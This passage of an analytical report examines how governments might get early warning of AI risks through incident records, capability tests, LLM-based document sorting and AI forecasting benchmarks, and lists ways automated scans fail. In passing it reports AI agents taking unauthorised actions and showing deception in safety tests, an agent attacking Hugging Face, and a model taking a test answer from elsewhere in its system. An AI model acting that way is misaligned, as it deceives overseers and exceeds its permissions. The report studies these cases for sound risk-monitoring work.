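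Records of past incidents and near misses give less notice than a horizon scan but stronger evidence. Someone has usually been harmed, or nearly harmed, before the warning comes, but officials then know that such harm is possible. A bank that read in 2019 about a fraud using a chief executive's cloned voice had more than four years to change how its staff approved large payments before the $25 million Arup fraud.

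The records would be more useful if reports came faster. Xbow took seven months to describe its agent's break-in. Anthropic was quicker, publishing its account of the Chinese spying campaign two months after detecting it in September 2025. Misuse reports are also limited to what a company can see on its own service and chooses to publish. They will not include criminals who run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers.

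News-based records have other gaps. Journalists are more likely to cover famous companies than small ones, and new kinds of fraud than familiar ones. Victims of sexual deepfakes may not want publicity, and people wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn why. Reports also come in clusters. Several companies disclosed misbehaving agents in the weeks after the Hugging Face case, so a chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden rise even though some of them had happened months earlier. Without knowing how much people use AI, nobody can tell from a rising count whether each use has become more dangerous.

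Researchers could estimate how much the records miss with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one database holds n₁ incidents, another holds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one database lists 300 incidents, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,000, of which the two databases together contain only 440. The formula assumes that appearing in one database does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Databases that draw on the same newspapers violate that assumption, so the true total would probably be higher than 1,000.

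Incident records can also test whether lists of risks are complete. Researchers at MIT use a language model to sort cases from the AI Incident Database into the same family of risk categories that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated. This helps show which known risks appear most often in the news. It is weak evidence that the experts' list is complete, because almost any event fits a category as broad as "dangerous AI capabilities". All three 2026 cases would fit that category or "weapons and cyberattacks", but neither label would have led OpenAI to watch for a message board. A stricter test would freeze the list on a set date, use only later incidents, and let judges say when an incident matched no category specific enough to act on.

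### Capability tests as warnings

Testing a model's abilities may give warning before anyone is harmed. It can also prompt action, because a company can decide in advance how it will respond to a given result. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after internal tests in summer 2026. In September it announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The cryptographic weaknesses were also discovered because both companies test their models' code-breaking before release.

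But once models reach a test's top score, the test can no longer show how much further they could go. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the firm's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). He thought such tests were still very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. A low score can also be falsely reassuring if the test is too easy to prepare for or leaves out an important skill.

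A capability score also does not show what a model will do unasked, so evaluators have to watch its behaviour during the test as well. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation did this and found agents built on the two companies' models taking unauthorised actions online. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards already on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

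## Language models that sort documents, propose risks and forecast

Researchers publish hundreds of thousands of papers every month, and a panel of experts can read only a small part of them. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can process text on that scale. A scanning team can use them to sort documents, propose issues and estimate how likely an event is. Researchers have tested forecasting the most thoroughly of these uses, but have hardly tested how well the models propose issues.

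### Sorting 300,000 articles a month

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which belongs to Britain's defence ministry, scans for new science and technology that could matter to the armed forces. Its analysts used to review up to 800 articles a month and found something useful in about 1% of them. Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future* describes the pipeline that Dstl's Discovery team built to take over most of this reading:

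1. The software collects academic papers and other material from public online sources.
2. A topic model, which groups texts that use similar words, sorts millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics.
3. A database of links between papers picks out those with few connections to the rest, because a paper that fits no established group may contain something new.
4. A filter shortens the list using more than 200 key phrases and the age of each article.
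5. A language model assesses documents against criteria that the team has written into its instructions.

The pipeline now sorts more than 300,000 articles a month, and the share of useful articles among those analysts read has risen to as much as 40%. If analysts still read 800 articles a month and always achieved the best rate, they would find 320 useful ones instead of eight. The project won a government award for innovative methods in 2025.

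However, a hit is an article that an analyst judged useful, whatever happened afterwards, so the 40% can't be compared with the British health centre's 14% precision, which was based on technologies' later impact. The case study also gives no figure for sensitivity. Analysts see only the articles that the pipeline passes on, so the hit rate could still be 40% if the pipeline were discarding most of the important ones.

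When real signals are rare, a filter with a high hit rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 300 of the 300,000 articles contain a real signal, and that a filter has a sensitivity (hit rate) of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It will pass on 270 of the signals and 1% of the other 299,700 articles, which is 2,997 false alarms. Its precision will be only 8%. To reach 40% precision with the same sensitivity, the filter could let through no more than 405 false alarms, which requires a specificity of about 99.9%.

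A more cautious filter could reach 40% much more easily, by passing on only the 100 most obvious articles:

| Filter | Articles passed on | Real signals among them | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% specificity | 3,267 | 270 | 8% | 90% |
| About 99.9% specificity | 675 | 270 | 40% | 90% |
| Only the most obvious articles | 100 | 40 | 40% | 13% |

The last two filters would give analysts the same hit rate, although one misses 30 signals and the other misses 260. Checking a random sample of the rejected articles would not help much, because 1,000 of them would contain on average only 0.1 missed signals with the better filter and 0.9 with the worse one. Analysts would have to read many thousands to tell the two filters apart. It would take less work to plant past articles that gave early notice of something important and count how many get through, provided the language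 model does not already know what followed.

The key phrases may also limit what Dstl can find. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* used a panel of experts partly because people can identify issues that have no established keywords yet. A language model doesn't need keywords either, since its instructions can describe a kind of harm in general terms. But if a phrase filter runs first, an article about a harm that nobody has named will never reach the model.

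### What tests of sorting have measured

Researchers at Britain's national horizon-scanning centre for health have published much more detailed tests. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools they built there. SCANAR runs many news searches at once, removes duplicates and ranks the results. AIDOC then helps analysts decide what to read first.

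AIDOC starts with a few documents that an analyst has marked as relevant. It converts every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the documents by how similar they are to the relevant ones. The analyst reads and marks some of the top documents, and the tool sorts the rest again. In the fullest version, a language model also checks whether each document meets the scan's criteria, and the tool moves those that pass up the list.

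To test AIDOC, Schmidt and colleagues replayed 12 old scans in which an analyst had already marked every document. They also used four sets of papers from published reviews in environmental toxicology. Their main result is that analysts could find 95% of the relevant documents with about 65% less reading. But with the language model, analysts could on average have skipped only about 51% of the irrelevant documents in the 12 scans, compared with 60% across all 16 sets, because the toxicology papers were easier to sort.

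Even this saving is theoretical, because an analyst during a real scan does not know how many relevant documents remain and so cannot tell when they have found 95% of them. Schmidt and colleagues therefore added a statistical rule for when to stop. With its standard settings, the rule met the 95% target in every set but cut the reading by only 20% on average. At that rate, a team using the rule on 300,000 articles a month would still have to read 240,000. Dstl's pipeline saves far more work, but no published figure shows how many relevant documents it misses.

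AIDOC did well on narrow topics, even when relevant documents were rare. In a scan of research funding for women's health, only five of 677 documents were relevant, and the version with the language model found all five within the first 8% of the documents. But in a scan about repurposed medicines, where analysts had needed to look up each medicine in another database, sorting the documents with AIDOC was no better than reading them in random order.

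The most informative case for early warning is a scan of 1,262 news articles about quantum technology in health care. Many of the relevant articles described distant, speculative uses. Without the language model, AIDOC had found 53% of the relevant articles after half the reading, compared with 50% expected from random order. Adding the language model raised this to 88%, and it rose to 96% when Schmidt and colleagues stopped counting the vague and distant articles as relevant.

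The speculative articles therefore caused most of the errors. Schmidt and colleagues think that such material is hard even for people to sort and that the analysts marked too much of it as relevant, so some of the tool's apparent errors may be the analysts' mistakes. A tool like this works best on technologies that are close to approval and already have standard names. A scan for new AI risks would be more like the quantum scan than the women's health scan.

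All these results also depend on scoring one analyst's decisions as correct. If the analyst overlooked an important article, the tool would score lower for ranking it near the top. The tests can show that software reproduces a person's choices with less reading, but not that it finds anything the person missed. SCANAR may eventually help because it saves everything it retrieves, including what analysts reject. When a technology turns out to have been missed, reviewers can check whether the search failed to find it or an analyst passed over it.

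Other studies of sorting are at an earlier stage:

- *Identification of Emerging Trends Utilizing Large Language Models* (2023) analysed about 90,000 papers on water networks. Its method ranks topics by growth in "intensity" and "diffusion", which are roughly how much researchers write about a topic and how widely it spreads. According to VTT's *Digitizing water management for efficiency and impact*, from the Finnish research centre behind the work, experts contributed at key points. The study's abstract reports no accuracy figures, but anyone with the 2023 ranking could now check which topics kept growing.
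- Ruan, Salatino and colleagues (2026), in *Research Entity Extraction and Topic Detection from UKRI Grant Proposals*, compared three ways of identifying research topics in applications for public funding. Researchers apply for money long before they publish results, so proposals could give more lead time than papers. The findings are preliminary and cover only 42 proposals.
- *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to sort descriptions of AI risks into seven classes and matched human coders 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were debatable. One text warned that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks, which the model classed as misinformation and the human coders as discrimination.

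The last result suggests that models can reliably file a risk under a known heading. That helps organise a long list, but known headings, by definition, do not describe an unfamiliar risk well.

Readers of an automated scan also need to know what the software did. Horizon scans in health already report their methods poorly. *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*, by O'Keefe et al., proposes the minimum details that scanning teams should publish when they use AI. The proposal reflects the judgement of staff at the same British centre rather than wider agreement.

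### Asking a model for new issues

A model can also write the list itself. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) describes a system that needs only a topic name, such as "Automotive". It extracts current trends from news articles, uses them to write forecasts, and gives each forecast a probability. In February 2024, the system used about 45,000 articles from the previous six months to write 150 forecasts on 15 topics. In October, a fact-checking program searched the news to determine which forecasts had come true, and its results matched a manual check in all 150 cases.

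The system's method for estimating probabilities is unusual. When a language model answers "70%", it has also given some weight to other answers, such as 60% or 40%. The system averages all of them:

P = Σ (eʷ × p) / Σ eʷ

Here p is a possible answer and w is the logarithm of the probability that the model would give that answer, so eʷ is the probability. If a model had a 60% chance of answering 70%, a 30% chance of answering 60% and a 10% chance of answering 40%, the result would be 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 40, or 64%. The spread of the answers is also a measure of the model's uncertainty.

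Soru and Marshall removed forecasts that the system wrote after the event had already happened. They used half of the remaining forecasts to adjust the probabilities and tested the system on the other 72. Its Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for OpenAI's GPT-4o without the added steps and 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

This is a modest result. If three-quarters of the events happened, someone who answered 75% every time would have scored 0.1875, practically the same as the system. The system also used GPT-4o to estimate the probabilities, which OpenAI released in May 2024, three months after the system wrote the forecasts. Soru and Marshall do not explain how they kept news from those months out of the searches that informed the probabilities.

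Even a perfect Brier score would not show that the system had proposed anything worth knowing, because a generator could score well by predicting that carmakers will release more electric cars. Soru and Marshall leave the forecasts' usefulness for later evaluation. They also did not check how many of the important events of 2024 appeared among the 150 forecasts, which would have given a rough measure of sensitivity.

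The closest study on AI risks in particular is *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026), in which researchers asked five general-purpose models to list and rank the risks that AI poses in this branch of lung medicine. The researchers think this could be a quick and cheap first step before a Delphi study, but never a substitute for one. They treat the models' answers as hypotheses about what people already say about AI safety, because the models learned from that discussion. If so, a model will most readily suggest risks that many people have written about, which governments need the least help finding.

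Some evidence counts against this view. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, used to doubt that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but stopped doubting it after they solved important open problems in mathematics. However, a mathematician or a program can check a proof as soon as it exists, so a model can try thousands of bad ideas and keep the good one. Nobody can check a proposed risk that quickly, so a list of a thousand plausible risks with one good idea in it may be no use to an official.

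Researchers do not yet seem to have tested directly whether models raise important issues that experts missed. Organisers of the existing panels could do so with little extra work by adding 20 machine-written issues to the anonymous long list without identifying them. If several reached the final list and few participants had heard of them, this would show that the model can propose issues that experts consider both new and important. A few years later, reviewers could check the human and machine-written issues against events.

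### Panels of simulated experts

Once someone has named a risk, a language model can also help estimate its size. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the experts in a structured panel with language models. It tests them on three benchmarks and by reproducing three studies that had used human experts, and it describes the models' estimates as accurate and calibrated. Such a panel could repeat its work whenever new evidence appeared, whereas Saeri and colleagues could hardly repeat their 272-person Delphi study every month.

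*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared simulated experts with human ones on a model of ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and always within 15%. But the human experts expected the risk to rise steadily as AI became able to do harder tasks, while the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell.

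The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. This may reflect real agreement, or one model playing several roles may give much the same answer each time. The apparent agreement could mislead an official who takes agreement among experts as a sign of certainty. The comparison also shows only that the models' answers resemble those of experts, who may be wrong, as the virologists were about novices in the laboratory.

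### ForecastBench and the market price

Researchers can score models' forecasts against outcomes when the questions are resolvable. The Forecasting Research Institute does this continuously with ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from public forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Software generates the other half by filling templates with published data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict, so these questions cover only quantities that somebody already measures.

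In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and removes old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached likely parity.

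AI systems that were "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters may still be more or less accurate than them. The institute tested each system for a difference in accuracy and obtained p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's and about 0.15 for the others, too high to rule out equal accuracy. The human figures were also two years old, as 39 superforecasters had answered one set of questions in July 2024. The institute used a statistical adjustment to compare their results with those of AI systems that answered later sets. It acknowledged that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

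Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which improves accuracy. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in protecting their reputation, but the tournament research supports its point about teams.

Good Judgment's other, more serious objection is that an AI system could score well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the market's price. ForecastBench shows participants the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

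*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used more than 420,000 forecasts from the benchmark to measure how much the price is worth. The scores below use an index where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price unchanged | 70.9 |
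| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's own models barely beat a constant answer of 50% when they weren't given the market price, and they did worse than copying the price when they were. About three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than copying the price would have. Dominus also compared each of 527 forecasters with the market. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. This comparison puts the forecasters at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one participants saw.

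The objection does not account for Cassi's result. Its system scored well above a forecaster that copies market prices, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. One of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Dominus also cautions that a forecast close to the price does not prove copying, since a system could reach the same figure independently.

For early warning, though, the first row of the table matters most, because a risk that nobody has noticed has no market price. That row probably understates what AI can do, because those models lacked the news searches and other tools that the leading systems use. A fairer test for scanning would give Cassi's system the same questions with no price and no access to any market. This would show how much of its accuracy remains when no crowd has thought about the question first.

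Good Judgment describes another test, in which the Financial Times compared forecasts of US interest rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The AI's forecasts matched the market's, and its explanations cited market trackers as a main source. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters held at a 100% chance of a cut, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The cut happened, but all three forecasts had favoured it, so this one result is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement.

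### Bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids part of the copying problem by hiding its professionals' forecasts from the bots. It gives the bots and professionals the same questions, combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one, and does the same for ten professionals. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
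|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no clear progress on the professionals through mid-2025 but had almost closed the gap by the next comparison, in spring 2026. Both teams answered the same 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score against the professionals ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be by larger margins.

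Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the difference between the two teams in summer was far too small to show which was better. Individual professionals kept a slight lead. Nine of the ten had beaten every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Including more bots did not make a better team, as a combination of all 274 scored −12.08. An agency using AI forecasts would do better to combine a few strong systems than every model it could find.

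Bots have also caught up in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with people. When the blogger Scott Alexander wrote *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) in July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer contest. AI systems then took the first two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

Most of the Metaculus questions are about events a few months away, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. A government could use such forecasts now for the near-term questions it already asks.

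### From supplied questions to new risks

In all these contests, somebody else had written the questions. A warning system has to write its own, so its sensitivity is a product of two shares:

sensitivity = share of important developments that somebody asks about × share of those that the forecaster flags

If a scanning team writes questions about 30% of the important developments, and its forecaster gives a high enough probability to 60% of those, the team will catch 18% of the total. A perfect forecaster would raise this to 30%, but covering twice as many important developments with the same forecaster would raise it to 36%. Forecasting as well as superforecasters improves only the 60% figure.

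In June 2026, a forecasting system could have estimated the chance of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but only if someone had thought to ask about it.

Cheap forecasts can still help with the search by letting a team ask many more questions. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody can yet tell whether these forecasts are right, but for about $700 a ministry could get one for each of the 88 issues that the latest conservation panel scored. It could also afford to follow up the 76 false alarms that might come with each true warning of a rare harm.

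A team could use this capacity for early warning by having a model turn each weak signal into several resolvable questions. For instance, when OpenAI reported in 2024 that a model had obtained an answer from elsewhere in its test system, a second model could have written one question about whether an agent would leave such a system within two years and another about whether it would attack an outside company. A forecasting system would then estimate the probabilities, and people would review those that were highest or rising quickly. Good Judgment already uses AI to generate questions, with people checking its client work. No published test shows how many important developments a process like this would catch.

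Some habits that improve forecasts may weaken warnings. Metaculus reminds its own bots on every yes-or-no question that "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible advice for a tournament, where most dramatic events don't happen, but it is less suitable for spotting the few that do. A warning team could keep the cautious probability for scoring and separately ask which unlikely outcomes would do the most damage.

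AI forecasters are particularly weak at predicting AI progress, and seem to have inherited superforecasters' tendency to underestimate it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, shortly before OpenAI solved one.

Officials also want to know what would happen if they acted, and parity on ordinary questions does not show that AI systems can predict this. "Will AI-assisted fraud double by 2028?" is an ordinary question, while "How much less likely is that if banks must confirm large payments by telephone?" is a conditional one. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to understand them fully. It was preparing a new test.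 Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead. Governments tend to act when a problem is already getting worse, so action and harm can rise together even if the action helps.

Unwelcome forecasts on unusual questions are also hard to trust. Alexander asked two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies were investing heavily in such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems do well. That may be correct, since forecasters have few comparable cases to learn from. But an official could dismiss any unwelcome warning about a new risk on the same grounds, and results from short-range tournaments would not show whether the official was right to do so.

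## How automated early warning can fail

An automated scan passes documents through several stages, and an important signal can be lost at any of them. Losses that look tolerable at each stage can add up to about half of a government's warnings. If collection, filtering, interpretation and ranking each keep 85% of the important signals they receive, only 0.85⁴, or 52%, reach an analyst.

The table lists the main failures in the order they occur. "Expected" marks those for which the reasoning is stronger than the measurements.

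| Stage | Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The model's provider blocks sensitive documents | Measured in one literature review |
| Collection | The scan misses sources in other languages | Measured for human searches, expected for models |
| Collection | Planted text makes one claim look like many | Measured in chatbots, expected in scans |
| Filtering | Rules built from known risks remove new ones | Expected |
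| Interpretation | The model invents or distorts facts | Measured, but outside scanning |
| Ranking | The model judges research poorly | Measured on small samples |
| Ranking | The model favours much-discussed topics | Expected |
| Agreement | Different models miss the same things | Measured on test questions, expected in scans |
| Evaluation | The model already knows how a backtest ends | Expected |
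| Use | Analysts get too many alerts or stop checking them | Measured in medicine, expected in scanning teams |

### Documents that never reach the model

Public scans can't see companies' unpublished work, and they can also miss published documents if an AI service refuses to process them. Derdouri and Masago (2026), in *LLM Workflow for Land-Use Prediction Evidence Synthesis*, used the language model Qwen Max to review research that predicts how countries will use their land. The service blocked 7 of 2,084 papers in one round of full reading and 2 of 345 in a later round, calling them "sensitive" geopolitical content. That is well under 1%, but the blocked studies were concentrated in contested regions. A scan for security risks that relied on such a service could therefore miss some of the most relevant documents.

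These refusals were at least explicit, whereas a model that leaves a sensitive passage out of a summary produces no error message. Scanning teams can log every refusal and failed download by country and subject, then give the affected documents to a person or to another company's model.

Language creates a larger gap. Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021), in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, searched for conservation studies in 16 languages. The non-English studies extended the geographical coverage of the English ones by 12% to 25%. Automation could well narrow this gap, since language models read far more languages than a typical panel. But the team still has to collect the non-English sources, and the model has to sort them as well as it sorts English ones. A team could check the sorting by translating 100 known signals into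 several languages and comparing how many pass in each.

Planted text causes false alarms as well as misses. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a Russian network in 33% of its tests. The network published through about 150 websites, which made one source look like many. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of only about 5% with different questions, and attributed the problem mainly to a lack of reliable sources on some subjects.

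The lower figure is only partly reassuring for early warning, because reliable sources are nearly always scarce when a risk is new. A few pages might be enough to start a false alarm, or to discredit a true one by surrounding it with nonsense. A scan would be harder to manipulate if it counted independent sources instead of documents, so that 50 articles based on one press release counted once.

### Filters built from known risks

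People write filters, such as Dstl's key phrases, from what they already worry about. Asking a chatbot for a wider list may not help. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 what types of weak signal might warn of an outbreak. Copilot listed standard kinds of disease surveillance, such as counting fever cases in emergency departments and watching for bird die-offs. It gave practically the same answer when asked about signals that a disease would spread beyond its first outbreak. This is one anecdote about an old chatbot, but a team that built its filter from such a list would mostly find what health agencies already watch.

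A language model can be less strict than a person when screening records. In the land-use review, Qwen Max excluded 84.7% of 11,688 records based on their titles and abstracts, while human screeners excluded 91.8%. The model therefore left nearly twice as large a share for further reading. The published percentages don't establish the model's sensitivity, because they don't show how many records the model excluded but people kept.

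Many teams check a model's sorting with a second model. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes a study that used a DeepSeek model to pick out papers on AI ethics and safety, then repeated the work on samples with Google's Gemma, a model from a different family. When the two models disagreed about whether to keep a paper, human reviewers agreed with the DeepSeek model in 29 of 34 cases. This is a sensible way to check disagreements, but nobody reviews a paper that both models wrongly reject, so a low rate of disagreement can mean either that both models are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

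A better way to test a filter on unfamiliar risks is to remove a familiar risk from it. The team could delete every phrase and example about voice cloning, then run the filter on articles from before the first known voice-cloning fraud in 2019. If the filter no longer catches the early reports, it would probably also miss reports of a harm that has no name yet. This test works best on phrase filters, because a recent language model's training data already covers what voice cloning led to.

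### Invented and distorted evidence

After filtering, the model has to describe what a document contains, and it often adds background from memory. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess instead of declining to answer. Its rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The first four figures below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the other two from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

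| Model | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

A rate of 50% means that a model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of its answers were wrong. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. Opus 5.5's overall score of 48 is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. That score and its 50% rate imply that it was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on about 17%, so roughly one in five of its answers was wrong. Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but an official reading its answers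 would have had more false statements to catch.

These figures are a poor estimate of how often a scanner would invent evidence, because the test measures recall, whereas a scanner has the article to work from. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October, so these rates can't be compared with earlier ones. The European Broadcasting Union got a worse result in 2025 from tests closer to scanning. AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Newer models may do better.

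Companies' own figures are little help in choosing a model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% later on launch day. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 50%, so the two were measuring different things. A high general ranking is not enough either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI set for its employees, even though two of them top its capabilities index.

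The land-use review suggests that having models fill in fixed fields could partly remedy this. When Derdouri and Masago had Qwen Max fill in fields such as dates and categories, its agreement with expert coders scored 0.84 to 0.87. Its free-text summaries averaged 0.79 and varied more. A scanning team could require a date, a place and an exact quotation for every alert. Software can confirm that the quotation appears in the document, but an analyst would still have to judge whether it supports the claim.

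### Weak judgement of what matters

Ranking signals by importance resembles choosing which research is worth doing, since in both cases the results are not yet known. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on model-written proposals for AI safety research. Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

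The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77%. The margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, so even 60% is barely better than chance. Nearly all the other models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A high score on those tests therefore does not guarantee good judgement about research.

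Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, and Baig and colleagues reached the human figure of 77% partly by keeping the clearest cases. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A scanning panel that ranks issues in an afternoon works under similar limits.

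Models do much better at other parts of research. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at designing experiments, and the best model beat the expert baseline. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This limits their use for early warning, where the scanner's job is to choose the question.

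*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested the same ability on a larger scale. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the human papers but rarely matched their specific approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from a model gave the lowest ratings to ideas that appeared in no human paper.

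That result counts against the hope that models will notice what everyone else has overlooked. It is not conclusive, because the experts judged expected success and people often underrate unfamiliar ideas. Citations are a less subjective test, but *TastyBench* reports that models were also poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. It also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

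Models may also rank a topic highly just because people write about it a lot. This is expected from how they learn. A team could easily test for it by giving the model two versions of the same report, one about a famous AI company and one about an unknown firm, and comparing the ranks. If the famous company's version ranks higher, the team could reserve part of each shortlist for signals with almost no coverage.

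### Many agencies with the same blind spot

Suppose five governments each run a scan that detects 70% of emerging risks. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five overlook a given risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five use the same model on the same sources, the chance could be close to 30%. Officials who compared the results might take the scans' agreement as confirmation.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random errors would match a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If that holds for scanning, agencies that all buy the best available models will tend to miss the same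 risks.

On vaguer tasks, models from different families often disagree. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three models to judge, among other things, whether AI systems had answered safely, and all three gave the same label on only 22.4% of items. But models that often disagree on labels may still miss the same things. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two judge models each matched human labels about 82% of the time, and both did worst on the category where the human annotators agreed least. Weak signals are ambiguous by definition, so every model may misjudge them for the same reason people do.

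The useful measurement is how often two scans miss the same important development. If each independently misses 30% of developments, both will miss 9%, and using both raises sensitivity from 70% to 91%. If both miss the same 25%, the second scan raises sensitivity only to 75% and may not be worth its cost. Agencies could calculate this overlap from a shared list of past developments. They would probably gain more from different sources and a human panel than from a second model reading the same news.

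### Backtests with a known ending

A backtest can make an automated scan look better at early warning than it is. Suppose a team feeds in documents from 2017 and checks whether the system flags deepfakes. If the model was trained on text from 2026, that text covered what deepfakes led to, so the model would flag them whether or not the 2017 documents contained a usable signal. Hiding later documents from the search does not remove what the model learned in training.

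One remedy is to use a model whose training ended before the outcome. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposes an example from computer security. A model whose training ended just after researchers published a defence would suggest ways to break it, and judges would compare its suggestions with the attack that later succeeded. Human competitors would have answered beforehand or come from another field, so they would not know the outcome either.

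This approach allows a clean test of an old model, but nobody would now deploy such a system, and a recent model leaves only a few months of events to score.

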